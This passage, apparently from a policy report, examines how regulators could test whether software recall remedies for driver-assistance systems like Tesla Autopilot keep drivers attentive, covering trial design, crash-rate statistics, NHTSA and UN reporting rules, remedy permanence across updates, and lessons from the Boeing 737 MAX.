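After the update, the driver looks away for about a third less time, and a report could truthfully say so. But the driver still looks away four times in ten minutes, and each time the car travels about 460 feet at 70 mph. A timer that allows 5 seconds would not give a warning for any of those looks.

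### A trial that could test a remedy

None of the three main studies measured everything a regulator would need.

| Study | Do drivers look back after an alert? | Do they look away less between alerts? | Do they learn the timing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | Measured, with about a third of the gaze data missing | Not measured | Measured through alerts, escalations and hand movements |
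| Reagan and colleagues | Not measured | Partly, through distracting tasks on highway trips | Not measured |
| Nkusi and colleagues | Not reported | Measured in a simulator, without separating time near alerts | Only hinted at by longer single looks |

NHTSA asked Tesla about tests with human participants but did not specify a test that would have shown whether the remedy keeps drivers attentive. A suitable trial would have to start before the update's general release, while the carmaker can still choose which cars get it first. It is too late for such a trial in the Autopilot recall because nearly all of the cars already have the remedy.

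The regulator could recruit 500 owners who already use the system regularly, so that getting used to a new car does not distort the results. Each car would have a separate camera that works in the dark and records the driver's gaze on every trip. The regulator should not rely on the carmaker's attention scores, because the update may change how the software calculates them.

After a month of recording with the old software, a randomly chosen half of the cars would receive the update, and the other half would receive it three months later. Both groups would get any other software changes at the same time, so that better steering or braking would not be mistaken for an effect of the warnings. Recording would continue for another three months after the second release. Mueller and colleagues could not tell whether behavior had settled by the fourth week, and a shorter trial would have the same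 problem.

The analysis would separate the seconds around each alert from the rest of the drive. If drivers looked back promptly after alerts but looked away just as much at other times, the warnings would have worked only as prompts. If long glances away tended to last just under the warning limit, drivers would probably have learned the timing.

Just before the second group received the update, every driver would also face one unannounced hazard in a simulator or on a closed track, with the version of the monitoring software then in their car. Each driver can be properly surprised only once, so this test needs many people. In the first simulator study, 8 of 22 drivers (36%) collided or came within 1.5 seconds of a collision. If the rate were similar with the old software, a trial would need about 90 drivers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall by half, at the 5% significance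 level. Detecting a fall by a third would take about 225 per group, so the trial needs roughly 500 owners.

The regulator would publish its criteria for success before the first car received the update. It might require that, in the third month, drivers with the update look away from the road for more than 2 seconds at least 30% less often per hour of assisted driving than drivers still waiting for it. It might also require a clear improvement among the most distracted tenth of drivers and a lower rate of near-collisions in the hazard test. These figures are illustrative, and the right ones depend on how much risk the regulator will accept.

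The comparison should include every owner assigned to each group, even those who switch the system off because the new warnings irritate them. If the regulator dropped those owners and they had been the least attentive, the update would appear to have made the remaining owners more attentive. The trial should also record how much each person uses the system, since an update that makes inattentive drivers stop using it may or may not make them safer.

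The main objection is that half of the participants would wait three months for a safety fix. The delay would affect 250 cars in a recall of two million, the owners would have agreed to it, and the regulator could end the trial early if one group was clearly in more danger. If that is still unacceptable, the carmaker could update the whole fleet in weekly waves, with cars assigned to each wave at random. But within weeks there would be no cars without the update left for comparison, too soon to show whether drivers had adapted.

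Drivers may also behave better because they know a camera is filming them. That would affect both groups, so comparing them would still be informative, but the trial might underestimate how much ordinary owners look away. The effect may be small for some drivers, since the Tesla driver who was locked out 12 times in a month had cameras recording throughout.

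## Crash and fleet data after an update

Without a randomized trial, a regulator has to judge an update mostly by comparing crashes before and after it. A fair comparison needs the number of crashes, the miles driven with the automated function on, the type of road, the software version, and whether each car had the remedy at the time. NHTSA routinely collects crash reports but not mileage, and the reports are incomplete.

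### Rates and rate ratios

The rate ratio is the crash rate after an update divided by the rate before it, so a ratio of 0.8 means a 20% fall. Both rates should be based only on miles driven with the function on. If owners responded to stricter warnings by using Autopilot half as much, Autopilot crashes per mile of all driving would fall by about half even if nobody became more attentive.

A change in where owners drive can be just as misleading. Suppose a fleet has 1 crash per million assisted miles on city streets and 0.2 on highways. Before an update, owners drive 50 million assisted miles on each type of road and have 60 crashes. Afterwards, they drive 20 million on city streets and 80 million on highways, and have 36 crashes. The overall crash rate has fallen by 40%, although neither type of road has become safer.

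Cars install an update on different days, so its release date is only a rough guide to which cars have the remedy. In its inquiry into the Autopilot remedy, NHTSA asked Tesla when it sent the remedy to each car and when the car installed it. The agency also asked how many cars each week had the optional single-pull setting turned on.

The season also affects crash data. Tesla released its remedy in December, so the first months of data came from winter driving. An evaluator would do better to compare those months with the previous winter than with the previous autumn, especially for low-traction crashes.

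### How many crashes a comparison needs

The smaller the effect of an update, the more crashes it takes to distinguish it from chance. If crashes are independent and mileage is the same before and after, the number of crashes needed in the first period is approximately:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/R) ÷ (ln R)²

R is the rate ratio that the evaluator wants to detect, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The expected number of crashes in the second period is N × R.

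| Fall in the crash rate | Crashes needed before | Crashes expected after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,493 | 1,343 |
| 20% | 355 | 284 |
| 30% | 150 | 105 |
| 50% | 49 | 25 |

These are minimums because crashes vary more than the formula assumes when weather or holiday traffic affects many cars at once, and because dividing the data by road type or software version leaves fewer crashes in each group.

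When NHTSA opened its query, it knew of 20 crashes in cars with the remedy. If it had also known that the old software would have led to exactly 25 crashes over the same miles, the best estimate would have been a 20% fall in crashes, with a 95% confidence interval from a 51% fall to a 24% rise. The actual uncertainty was greater, because NHTSA had not published any mileage from which to estimate the expected number of crashes.

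Comparing updated cars with the few still waiting doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier invented example, 20 crashes in cars with the remedy and 5 in cars without it gave a rate ratio of 0.5. The 95% interval is about 0.19 to 1.33, so the apparent halving could easily be due to chance. Most of the uncertainty comes from the group with only 5 crashes.

NHTSA's 20 crashes can still show which failures persist. One well-documented crash in which an updated car hit a plainly visible truck while the software classed its driver as attentive is enough to prove that this can still happen. But a remedy that prevented half of all such crashes would still leave some of each type, so the 20 crashes can't show whether this remedy had a large effect, a small one or none.

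### Which crashes reach the regulator

Most of NHTSA's information about crashes involving Level 2 systems comes from Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires carmakers to report certain crashes if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. The agency's older early-warning reports could not provide this information. They are quarterly, cover deaths and injuries only when someone alleges a defect, and do not identify cars with Level 2 systems, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

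The number of reports varies widely between companies. By the NTSB's count, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents from July 2021 to December 2025, about 85% of the total. Nine carmakers reported fewer than 10 each, eight reported between 10 and 31, and the other two reported 60 and 99. Yet Level 2 systems are common in other makes. Among 2023 models from nine large carmakers, excluding Tesla, 54% had lane centering and adaptive cruise control, which together make up a Level 2 system.

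Much of the difference probably comes from telematics, the equipment that sends data from a car to its manufacturer. Telematics was the source for 83% of Tesla's reports but, based on the NTSB's percentages, only about a quarter of other companies' reports. A company without such data has to wait for an owner, a lawyer or a journalist to get in touch, and the owner may not mention that the system was on.

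Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators asked about it. Both cars sent data to Ford, but the data did not show whether the airbags had deployed, because Ford had not designed its data programs to find reportable crashes. The Philadelphia car called 911 automatically, but the crash data it sent Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on.

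The order requires companies to report the crashes they learn about, but it doesn't require them to look for others. NHTSA's web page for the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that a company with advanced telemetry may report more crashes because it hears of more. A carmaker that invests in crash detection can therefore look more dangerous than one that doesn't. The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer of reportable crashes (H-26-2).

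None of this shows that Tesla's system is as safe as the others. Tesla owners may use it for more miles, and it may also crash more often per mile. The NTSB accepts that differences between the systems may explain part of the gap, but nobody can say how much without mileage data.

Comparing one company's crashes before and after an update avoids some of these problems, as long as the company's ability to detect crashes stays the same. If Ford improved its telematics in the same month that it tightened BlueCruise's warnings, reported crashes could rise even if actual crashes fell.

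Low crash counts are harder to overcome. Ford filed 35 reports in four and a half years. At that pace, it would take more than six years to collect the 49 pre-update crashes needed to detect a 50% fall, and about 46 years to collect the 355 needed to detect a 20% fall. Tesla averaged about 45 reports a month. If half of those were relevant, as in the Autopilot investigation, detecting a 20% fall would take about 16 months of data before the update and another 16 months after it. Tesla would almost certainly have changed the software again by then. Its reports also include crashes with Full Self-Driving, so detecting the same fall for Autopilot alone would take longer.

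### Changes to the order in 2025 and 2026

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, requires companies to report a Level 2 crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Companies must report within five days of learning of the crash, whereas the most serious cases used to be due within one day. The need for a tow no longer makes a Level 2 crash reportable by itself, although it still does for automated driving systems, which do all of the driving themselves. The NTSB's 2026 report still lists towing among the Level 2 criteria, which contradicts the text of the order.

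This change could easily make an update look effective when it wasn't. Suppose a car slides off a wet road and needs a tow, but no airbag deploys and nobody is hurt. Its manufacturer had to report that crash in May 2025 but not in July. Reported crashes would fall that summer even if driving stayed the same, and people might credit the drop to any update released around then. To avoid this, an analyst has to remove from the earlier data the crashes that qualified only because of a tow.

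NHTSA reviewed the order again in 2026 and received 14 comments, most of which supported it but proposed changes. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, the agency left the order unchanged and declined to add fleet mileage. It described the order as an "early-warning mechanism" not currently designed for like-for-like comparisons, and said it could request mileage when investigating a particular company. The order is due to expire three years after its April 2025 amendment, but NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

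That is a reasonable defense of the order as a way to alert NHTSA to possible defects. The agency needs prompt reports of individual crashes to decide whether to investigate, and every extra field takes companies time to fill in. But if the agency requests mileage only once it suspects a defect, it may have to reconstruct the period before the update from whatever data the company kept. Outsiders can't compare the periods before and after the update because Tesla's reply in the Autopilot inquiry is confidential.

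The public crash file is little help to researchers. It gives the type of road for each crash but no mileage by road type. It omits the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number, so researchers can't match a crash to the date that car installed an update. Companies can also ask to keep the automation version and the crash narrative confidential.

Even the volume of reports is uncertain. NHTSA expects about 3,704 Level 2 crash reports a year and says this is consistent with what it has received under the new rules. The NTSB's count averages roughly 640 a year through 2025, under broader criteria. Growing use of the systems and different counting methods may explain part of the difference, but the notice does not reconcile the figures. Anyone using the reports to measure a trend would first have to resolve the discrepancy.

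### What a crashed car records

Nearly all new American cars have an event data recorder, which saves information such as speed and braking around the time of a crash. Federal rules list the data it must save, but the list doesn't include whether a Level 2 system was on or had warned the driver. In 2024, NHTSA extended the required recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20, but it didn't add a requirement to record data on automation.

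Ford voluntarily recorded such data in other modules, with mixed results. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module did not save data from the crash. Ford suggested a loss of power, but the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards, and the NTSB could not establish the cause of the failure. In Philadelphia, the same kind of module worked but was designed to keep only 2 seconds of data from before the impact. Investigators needed Ford's help to read the data and confirm that BlueCruise was on.

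These gaps affect crash data from both before and after the update. If nobody can tell whether the system was on, a crash may go uncounted or be put in the wrong group. If the recorder doesn't log warnings, investigators can't tell whether the software failed to detect the driver's inattention or the driver ignored an alert.

The European Union requires recorders in new cars to save the status of safety and accident-avoidance systems. This has applied to new types of car since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. The NTSB expects the requirement to, in effect, capture Level 2 use, although the rules don't mention it by name. NHTSA planned to consult on similar data for American cars but dropped the plan in 2025.

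In March 2026, the NTSB recommended that recorders in new Level 2 cars save whether the system was available and engaged, any alerts to the driver, and any faults (H-26-3). The recommendation replaced several from 2017, one of which had also asked NHTSA to make carmakers report the miles driven with automation on. Neither of the two new recommendations on crash data includes mileage, so if NHTSA adopted both, it could count crashes much better but would still have no routine way to calculate crashes per mile.

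### Insurance-based comparisons

Insurance claims are another way to count crashes. Insurers know how many cars they cover, and they receive claims even when a car has no telematics or its driver doesn't admit to using automation. Their records usually don't show whether the automation was on, so researchers tend to compare cars that have it with similar cars that don't.

A 2024 study by Jessica Cicchino for the insurer-funded IIHS, summarized by the NTSB, compared cars with partial automation to the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. It covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. The cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates after adjustment for factors including headlight quality and visibility. IIHS concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience.

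The result is evidence against the claim that adding such a system makes a car much safer overall. It is weaker evidence about the system's effect while it is on. Suppose owners use it for 10% of their miles and it cuts crashes by 20% during those miles. If crash rates are otherwise similar, the car's overall rate falls by only 2%, and by the formula above, detecting that would take about 39,000 crashes among the cars without the system. A 20% increase in crashes during those miles would be just as hard to detect.

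The study also did not test an update, and the cars are old by current standards. Insurers could adapt the method if carmakers gave them the date each car installed a remedy. They could then compare claims before and after that date, and use similar cars that received no update to account for changes in weather and traffic. This would work best for systems that owners use on most trips.

### Fewer warnings per mile

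Crashes are rare, but a fleet may produce thousands of warnings a day, so chance is hardly a problem when warnings are used instead. However, the number of warnings depends on the software as well as the driver. It equals the number of times drivers stop paying attention, multiplied by the share that the software detects, plus false alarms. In this invented example, three very different changes each reduce warnings from 8 per 100 miles to 5.

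| | Lapses in attention per 100 miles | Share detected | False alarms per 100 miles | Warnings per 100 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10 | 60% | 2 | 8 |
| Drivers pay more attention | 5 | 60% | 2 | 5 |
| The software is less sensitive | 10 | 40% | 1 | 5 |
| Drivers defeat the sensors for three-eighths of the miles | 10 | 37.5% | 1.25 | 5 |

Only the first change makes drivers more attentive. The second is possible in the Autopilot case, since Tesla altered the sensitivity of one part of the remedy after releasing it. Regulators could check for this by running a standard test like the one described earlier on each version.

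If an owner defeats the sensors by covering the camera or hanging a weight on the wheel, warnings in that car may drop suddenly to almost nothing, while a general improvement in attention would probably cause smaller drops across many cars. A regulator needs warning counts for each car to see the difference. NHTSA asked Tesla for strikes car by car, but asked for hands-on-wheel warnings only as totals by model and hardware version.

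Even warning counts for each car don't show which drivers have merely learned the timing of the warnings, so the counts are most useful for finding cars and software versions that need a closer look. That could include reviewing video from a sample of consenting owners.

### Crashes that an update would have prevented

Companies sometimes argue that an update would have prevented past crashes instead of waiting for data on new ones. NHTSA is examining nine crashes in which Full Self-Driving failed to alert drivers quickly in fog and other poor visibility. AP (2026) reported in March that Tesla had told regulators newer over-the-air upgrades would have prevented three of the nine.

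If a car saved its camera footage, engineers can test part of such a claim by running the footage through the new software to see whether it detects the problem sooner. AP does not report how Tesla reached its figure, or whether Tesla expected the car to brake by itself or the driver to respond to an earlier alert.

Suppose a car is heading for a stopped truck at 70 mph on a dry road, and the new software alerts the driver 4 seconds before impact. A driver who brakes firmly (at 0.7 g) after 1.5 seconds stops about 20 feet short of the truck. One who takes 3 seconds to react hits it at about 52 mph. The software performs identically in both cases, so whether an analyst can count the crash as prevented depends on the reaction time they assume.

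The benefit is easier to argue for when the car brakes automatically. The NTSB calculated that if the San Antonio car had started braking automatically 146 feet from the Honda, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74 mph. By one published estimate, this would have reduced the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. Even so, the NTSB called the benefit speculative, because a new federal standard for automatic braking sets no required speed reduction for cars traveling faster than 62 mph when braking begins.

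Past crashes are also a biased test. If engineers designed the upgrade with these nine in mind, it would do better on them than on new ones. Testing only on past crashes also can't show whether the upgrade would cause others, for instance by alerting drivers so often in light mist that they learn to ignore the alerts. In a fairer test, an independent laboratory would run both versions on recordings that Tesla had not used in development, including many uneventful drives in fog, and publish the reaction times it assumed.

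Tesla's claim doesn't explain six of the nine crashes or give the rate of poor-visibility crashes since the upgrade, though Tesla could be right about the other three and the upgrade may well be worth having. NHTSA requested that kind of evidence in the Autopilot inquiry, asking for both the expected and the actual reduction in crashes from each related update that Tesla had released outside the recall.

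## Checking that a fix survives later updates

Unlike a replaced part, a software remedy can disappear without physical work on the car. The carmaker can overwrite it with the next release or weaken it by changing a single number, and the owner may be able to switch it off in a menu. NHTSA's recall statistics are unlikely to show any of this, because a car would presumably still count as remedied after a later release made its warnings less strict.

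### What Tesla changed in its own remedy

NHTSA raised this problem in its May 2024 letter to Tesla, under the heading "Remedy Permanence". Within five months of the recall, Tesla had changed the sensitivity and the sample window of the stricter checks that apply when a driver turns Autopilot on. In monitoring software, sensitivity usually means how slight a sign of inattention can be and still count. The sample window is the period over which the software collects those signs before deciding whether to warn the driver.

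Suppose the software warns a driver who has looked away for 60% of a time window. With a 5-second window, the warning comes after 3 seconds of looking away, and with a 10-second window, after 6. At 70 mph, the car travels about 308 feet in the extra 3 seconds. Yet both versions would have the same list of features, since both monitor the driver more closely after activation.

NHTSA asked Tesla to list every later change to each of the remedy's five parts, the reason for the change and its effect on how well that part worked. The agency did not state whether Tesla had made its checks on driver attention stricter or looser. A looser setting could help if the original gave so many false alarms that drivers stopped taking the warnings seriously.

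NHTSA also asked for every change since July 2023 that might affect driver attentiveness or the car's detection of hazards, with the old and new version numbers. The letter covered changes Tesla might release in the next 120 days as well, but it was a single request, so it would have given the agency this advance warning only once.

The single-pull setting is even less permanent, because a driver can undo it without a new software release. NHTSA asked why Tesla let owners go back to the old double pull and why it had not made the single pull the default on recalled cars. Tesla could reasonably answer that a sudden change to a familiar control might itself confuse drivers, and the single pull was meant to prevent confusion about whether Autosteer was on.

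### How far the American rule reaches

American carmakers do not need permission to change the software in cars on the road. The main limit is the "make inoperative" rule (49 U.S.C. § 30122), which forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair shops from knowingly disabling a device or design element installed to comply with a federal safety standard. For instance, a carmaker could not send out an update that disabled electronic stability control, which a federal safety standard requires.

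As worded, the rule probably does not protect the Autopilot remedy, because no federal safety standard requires driver monitoring and Tesla recalled the cars for a defect, not for breaching a standard. Even where a standard applies, the rule protects only the standard's minimum, so a carmaker could weaken a device that exceeds the minimum as long as the device still complied.

Tesla still has a duty to correct the defect. If a later release brought it back, NHTSA could open a recall query or a new investigation. But the agency would first have to notice the change, then show that it created an unreasonable risk.

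Regulators would also have to distinguish a remedy that a later update undid from one that never worked. By November 2026, NHTSA had opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo robotaxis over violations around school buses. Most of the incidents came after Waymo had completed a software remedy in November 2025, according to CBT News. Either explanation would fit that pattern, so investigators need to know which software version each vehicle was running at the time of its incident.

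### Version records and reporting under UN rules

Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations control updates more closely. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires carmakers to have a certificate for their software update management system, the procedures they use to prepare, record and send updates. For each update, the carmaker must record its purpose, the functions it may affect, and whether any of those functions belong to an approved system. The carmaker must also confirm that the update has passed verification and validation. According to the software company itemis, the rules cover updates installed in a workshop as well as those sent over the air.

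An identifier called an RXSWIN links the approval to the software. The carmaker must be able to show at any time which software versions an RXSWIN stands for. The carmaker must also assess whether an update changes the entries in the approval file, invalidates the car's earlier test results, or alters functions in a way that affects the approval. If so, the approval may need an extension.

The Dutch authority RDW would make that decision for FSD (Supervised). EVXL's *Tesla FSD Safety Math Draws Senate Demand for NHTSA Review* (2026) reports that approvals in Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium are based on the Dutch one, so RDW's judgment about an update matters in at least five countries.

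These controls check that a car still meets its approval requirements, which may be less strict than a particular fix. Suppose a fix makes a car warn drivers after they have looked down for 2.5 seconds, and a later update raises this to 3.4 seconds. The car still meets the EU's 3.5-second limit at higher speeds. Unless the approval file gives the 2.5-second figure, the carmaker could conclude that the update does not affect the approval. The carmaker makes that first assessment itself, and the required record includes nothing about how drivers respond.

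UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, requires carmakers to monitor how their systems perform in use after approval, and to submit to an audit and physical tests. A GlobalAutoRegs summary of a proposed amendment describes mandatory reports of "safety-critical occurrences" to the approval authority, along with periodic reports on specified metrics.

A safety-critical occurrence is a collision that happens while the system is on and either causes an injury needing medical assistance or sets off an airbag or similar protection. "On" includes stand-by, so a crash just after the driver's steering interrupts the assistance can still count. But the definition leaves out a crash just after the driver has switched the system off completely, because it has no equivalent of the 30-second period in the American reporting order.

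Collisions this serious are rare, so drivers could become less attentive for months before the reports showed it. Periodic reports would reveal it sooner if they included how often drivers look away. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative asked at a UN working party in January 2026 whether there was evidence that earlier versions of Regulation 171 were safe enough, and whether anyone had done evaluations or surveys. The question was fair because the working party was already drafting another set of amendments.

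### Tesla's monitoring since 2024

The biggest documented change is in the sensor. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes since 2024. According to Tesla's manual, this monitoring does not activate when the camera is covered, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes. It is unclear how far the change applies to Autopilot as well as FSD.

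The switch from the steering sensor to the camera was probably an improvement for drivers whose eyes the camera can see. But it also makes the record harder to interpret, because a later fall in warnings could simply mean that the camera gives fewer false alarms.

Tesla later added a message that is unrelated to the warning thresholds but may still affect attention. After software update 2025.32.3, cars reportedly began telling some drivers "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". Raja Krishnamoorthi, the congressman whose letter about sleeping Tesla drivers is mentioned above, objected that the message encourages people to use a system that needs constant supervision when they are less able to supervise it.

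The message may help drowsy drivers who would keep driving anyway, since they may be safer if the car steers. But it could also persuade someone to continue who would otherwise have pulled over. Only a study of what drivers do after seeing the message could show which effect is larger, and a test of the monitoring software alone would measure neither.

Tesla's tolerance for phone use may also have changed. Asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, chief executive Elon Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", Digital Trends reports. His answer does not establish how the software behaved, but if its limits vary with traffic, testers have to repeat each measurement in the same traffic conditions. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of a busier road for a stricter release.

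### What 43 videos can show

Krishnamoorthi sent his letter to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy on September 9, 2026. He cited an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in the driver's seats of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026, according to *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (Office of Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi, 2026). He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated how the camera performs when drivers cover it or wear sunglasses or hats. He also asked what findings would lead the agency to treat the monitoring as a safety defect. To answer that, NHTSA would have to name a standard, which it has not yet done.

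Krishnamoorthi wanted an answer by September 30. Tesla, the department and NHTSA did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). None of them appears to have replied publicly since.

A genuine video of a driver sleeping through a minute of highway driving proves that the monitoring can fail, because the car either gave no warning in that time or failed to wake the driver. But viewers often cannot tell which system was on, as Carscoops noted of a clip of a sleeping Model X driver, and they rarely know the software version. Some clips may also be staged.

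The 43 videos of Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel cannot show how common sleeping is, because people film and post what is striking, and nobody knows how many hours of ordinary driving went unfilmed. The 17 videos from 2026 might reflect more sleeping, more Teslas with FSD, or more people looking out for sleeping drivers. Police figures have similar problems because they depend on where officers patrol. *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that NBC also found 13 cases in which drivers were fined for dangerous use of the system.

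To estimate how often drivers fall asleep, a regulator would need a random sample of assisted driving. If reviewers watched 30,000 randomly chosen hours and saw nobody asleep, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1 episode per 10,000 hours (3 ÷ 30,000). At that limit, a fleet that drove 10 million assisted hours a month could still have up to 1,000 episodes a month.

Crash reports need the same details. On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends reports that investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was on, and that the highway patrol had not released the car's model or software version. Without the version, outsiders cannot connect the crash to any change in Tesla's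 driver monitoring.

### A regression test for attention

Software engineers use regression tests to check that a new release has not broken something that worked before. A regulator could do the same for a remedy meant to keep drivers attentive. Engineers often compare a release with the one just before it, but the regulator should compare each release with the version that researchers tested with real drivers. If ten releases in a row each delayed the first warning by 0.2 seconds, each delay could pass as measurement error, yet the total would be 2 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels about 205 feet.

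The table sets out what a laboratory or regulator could check at each release. The numbers are illustrative.

| Repeat at every release | Change that should trigger a new study with drivers |
|---|---|
| Check which parts of the remedy are on after the update, and whether drivers can turn them off | Any part becomes optional or is off by default |
| Time the warnings in scripted looks away, with the camera clear and then covered | The first warning comes more than 0.5 seconds later |
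| Run recorded drives through the new monitoring software | Detection falls by more than 5 percentage points for any gaze location or group of drivers |
| Count the lapses that lead to a lockout | Drivers can have more lapses before a lockout, or the lockout is shorter |
| Measure how often drivers have to correct the automation | Drivers need to step in less than half as often |
| Review the messages that encourage drivers to use the system | A new message is aimed at tired or distracted drivers |
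| Compare gaze in a sample of consenting owners | Looks away of more than 2 seconds become 10% more frequent per assisted hour |

The list includes improvements to the automation because they can lead to the complacency described earlier. UNECE also warns of this in the introduction to Regulation 171.

Recorded drives let testers run both versions of the software on the same behavior. Suppose the old version detects 800 of 1,000 recorded looks away and the new one detects 780. If the new version misses 60 that the old one caught and catches 40 that the old one missed, the difference is barely larger than chance would explain: (60 − 40) ÷ √(60 + 40) = 2, against a usual threshold of 1.96. The 60 new misses may matter more than the total. If most are looks at a phone, the new version has a serious weakness that isn't apparent from the small overall drop.

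But these recordings show drivers responding to the old warnings. If the new software would have warned a driver 2 seconds earlier, nobody knows how that driver would have responded. The method can therefore test detection, but not whether warnings change behavior. As with the fog crashes, the recordings should be ones the carmaker did not use in development.

### The case for frequent updates

Carmakers can argue that checks like these would slow down updates that make cars safer. When Tesla finds a flaw, it can change the software in most of its fleet within months, without waiting for owners to visit a workshop. NHTSA closed its Smart Summon investigation after six over-the-air updates, according to NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* (2026). If an update would prevent five crashes a month, delaying it for a six-month study would allow 30 avoidable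 crashes.

This is a strong argument against testing every release with drivers before it goes out, but weaker evidence that frequent updates keep people attentive. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that Smart Summon was linked mainly to low-speed incidents with minor damage. Its updates changed how a car moves around a parking lot. Senators have also disputed Tesla's broader safety claims for FSD, objecting to "serious statistical problems" in the company's figures in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA (Office of Sen. Markey, 2026).

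Updates may also not reach every car. In its investigation of FSD in poor visibility, NHTSA (2026) said it would find out how many cars had Tesla's newer system for detecting reduced visibility, and which cars could run it. If older hardware cannot run the latest version, a regulator has to check the fix separately on each kind of hardware.

A regulator could keep most of the speed of wireless updates by treating changes differently according to their likely effect. Carmakers could release stricter warnings and better emergency braking immediately, and study drivers' responses afterwards. They would have to wait before loosening a warning, shortening a lockout or making part of a remedy optional, unless they could show that the existing version was causing harm, for example through constant false alarms. If the first weeks of data from a release looked bad, the carmaker could restore the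 fleet's earlier monitoring settings wirelessly.

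## How aviation tests crews and airport screeners

Airlines cannot install new flight software until a regulator approves it, so aviation authorities can test a fix with crews before anyone depends on it. But airliners generally have no system that tracks the pilots' gaze, so on an ordinary flight the authorities know less about where pilots are looking than a carmaker with a cabin camera knows about a driver. Regulators rely on design rules, simulator tests, training, and observers who ride along on normal flights.

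### Rules on crew error and alerts

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted its main rule on crew error, 14 CFR 25.1302, in 2013. Existing rules already covered equipment, training and pilots' licences, but an expert working group had noted that a design can itself contribute to crew error (FAA, 2013). *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* (eCFR) requires manufacturers to show that trained pilots can safely perform every task the equipment is intended for, using each system alone and in combination with the others. The equipment must behave predictably and, as far as practicable, let the crew manage errors reasonably expected in service.

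A companion rule, 25.1322, requires alerts to help the crew identify what is wrong and what to do about it. Alerts must also be easy to notice and understand, even when several go off at once.

Neither rule sets a maximum error rate or reaction time. The manufacturer proposes how it will show compliance, and the FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013) describes one acceptable way. For a new or complex function, this can include having airline pilots fly realistic scenarios in a simulator without being told how to respond. Specialists note the crew's workload and errors, and whether the crew catches those errors. Two teams of specialists could disagree about the same crew, which is much less likely when laboratories time a warning in a car. But the simulator tests cover what the crew does after a warning, which the European tests of driver monitoring leave out.

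### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward, which made the control column feel too light when the wing met the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The original version relied on a single sensor. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight, and did so again 5 seconds after the pilot corrected it.

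Boeing's safety assessment therefore had to predict how pilots would respond. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists the main assumptions that pilots would readily recognize the problem, would need no exceptional skill or strength to counter it, would act immediately to relieve the force on the column, and would follow procedures they had memorized. On the basis of these optimistic assumptions, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", a middle category that allows a less reliable system than "catastrophic" does. By convention, a major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic one must be rarer than once in a billion.

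Press reports put the assumed response time at either three or four seconds. ThePrint's breakdown of one second to recognize the failure and three more to react probably explains the difference. The assumption followed accepted FAA standards, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. But CBS News reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator, and found the condition "catastrophic". In both accidents, the first MCAS command lasted 9 or 10 seconds, so it would have finished before a pilot that slow responded.

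Boeing tested the hazard with pilots by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. But the engineers did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause this movement in service. A false high reading from the sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and brought up messages that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. Boeing had not tested whether pilots could recognize the stabilizer movement among these other warnings, as the accident crews had to.

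### Three crews and one emergency instruction

Three crews are known to have faced the fault in service.

| Flight | Crew's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, October 28, 2018 | Cut electric power to the stabilizer and trimmed by hand | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 29, 2018 | Countered more than 20 nose-down commands one at a time, the last few only partly | Crashed, killing 189 people |
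| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 10, 2019 | Cut power to the stabilizer, then apparently restored it | Crashed, killing 157 people |

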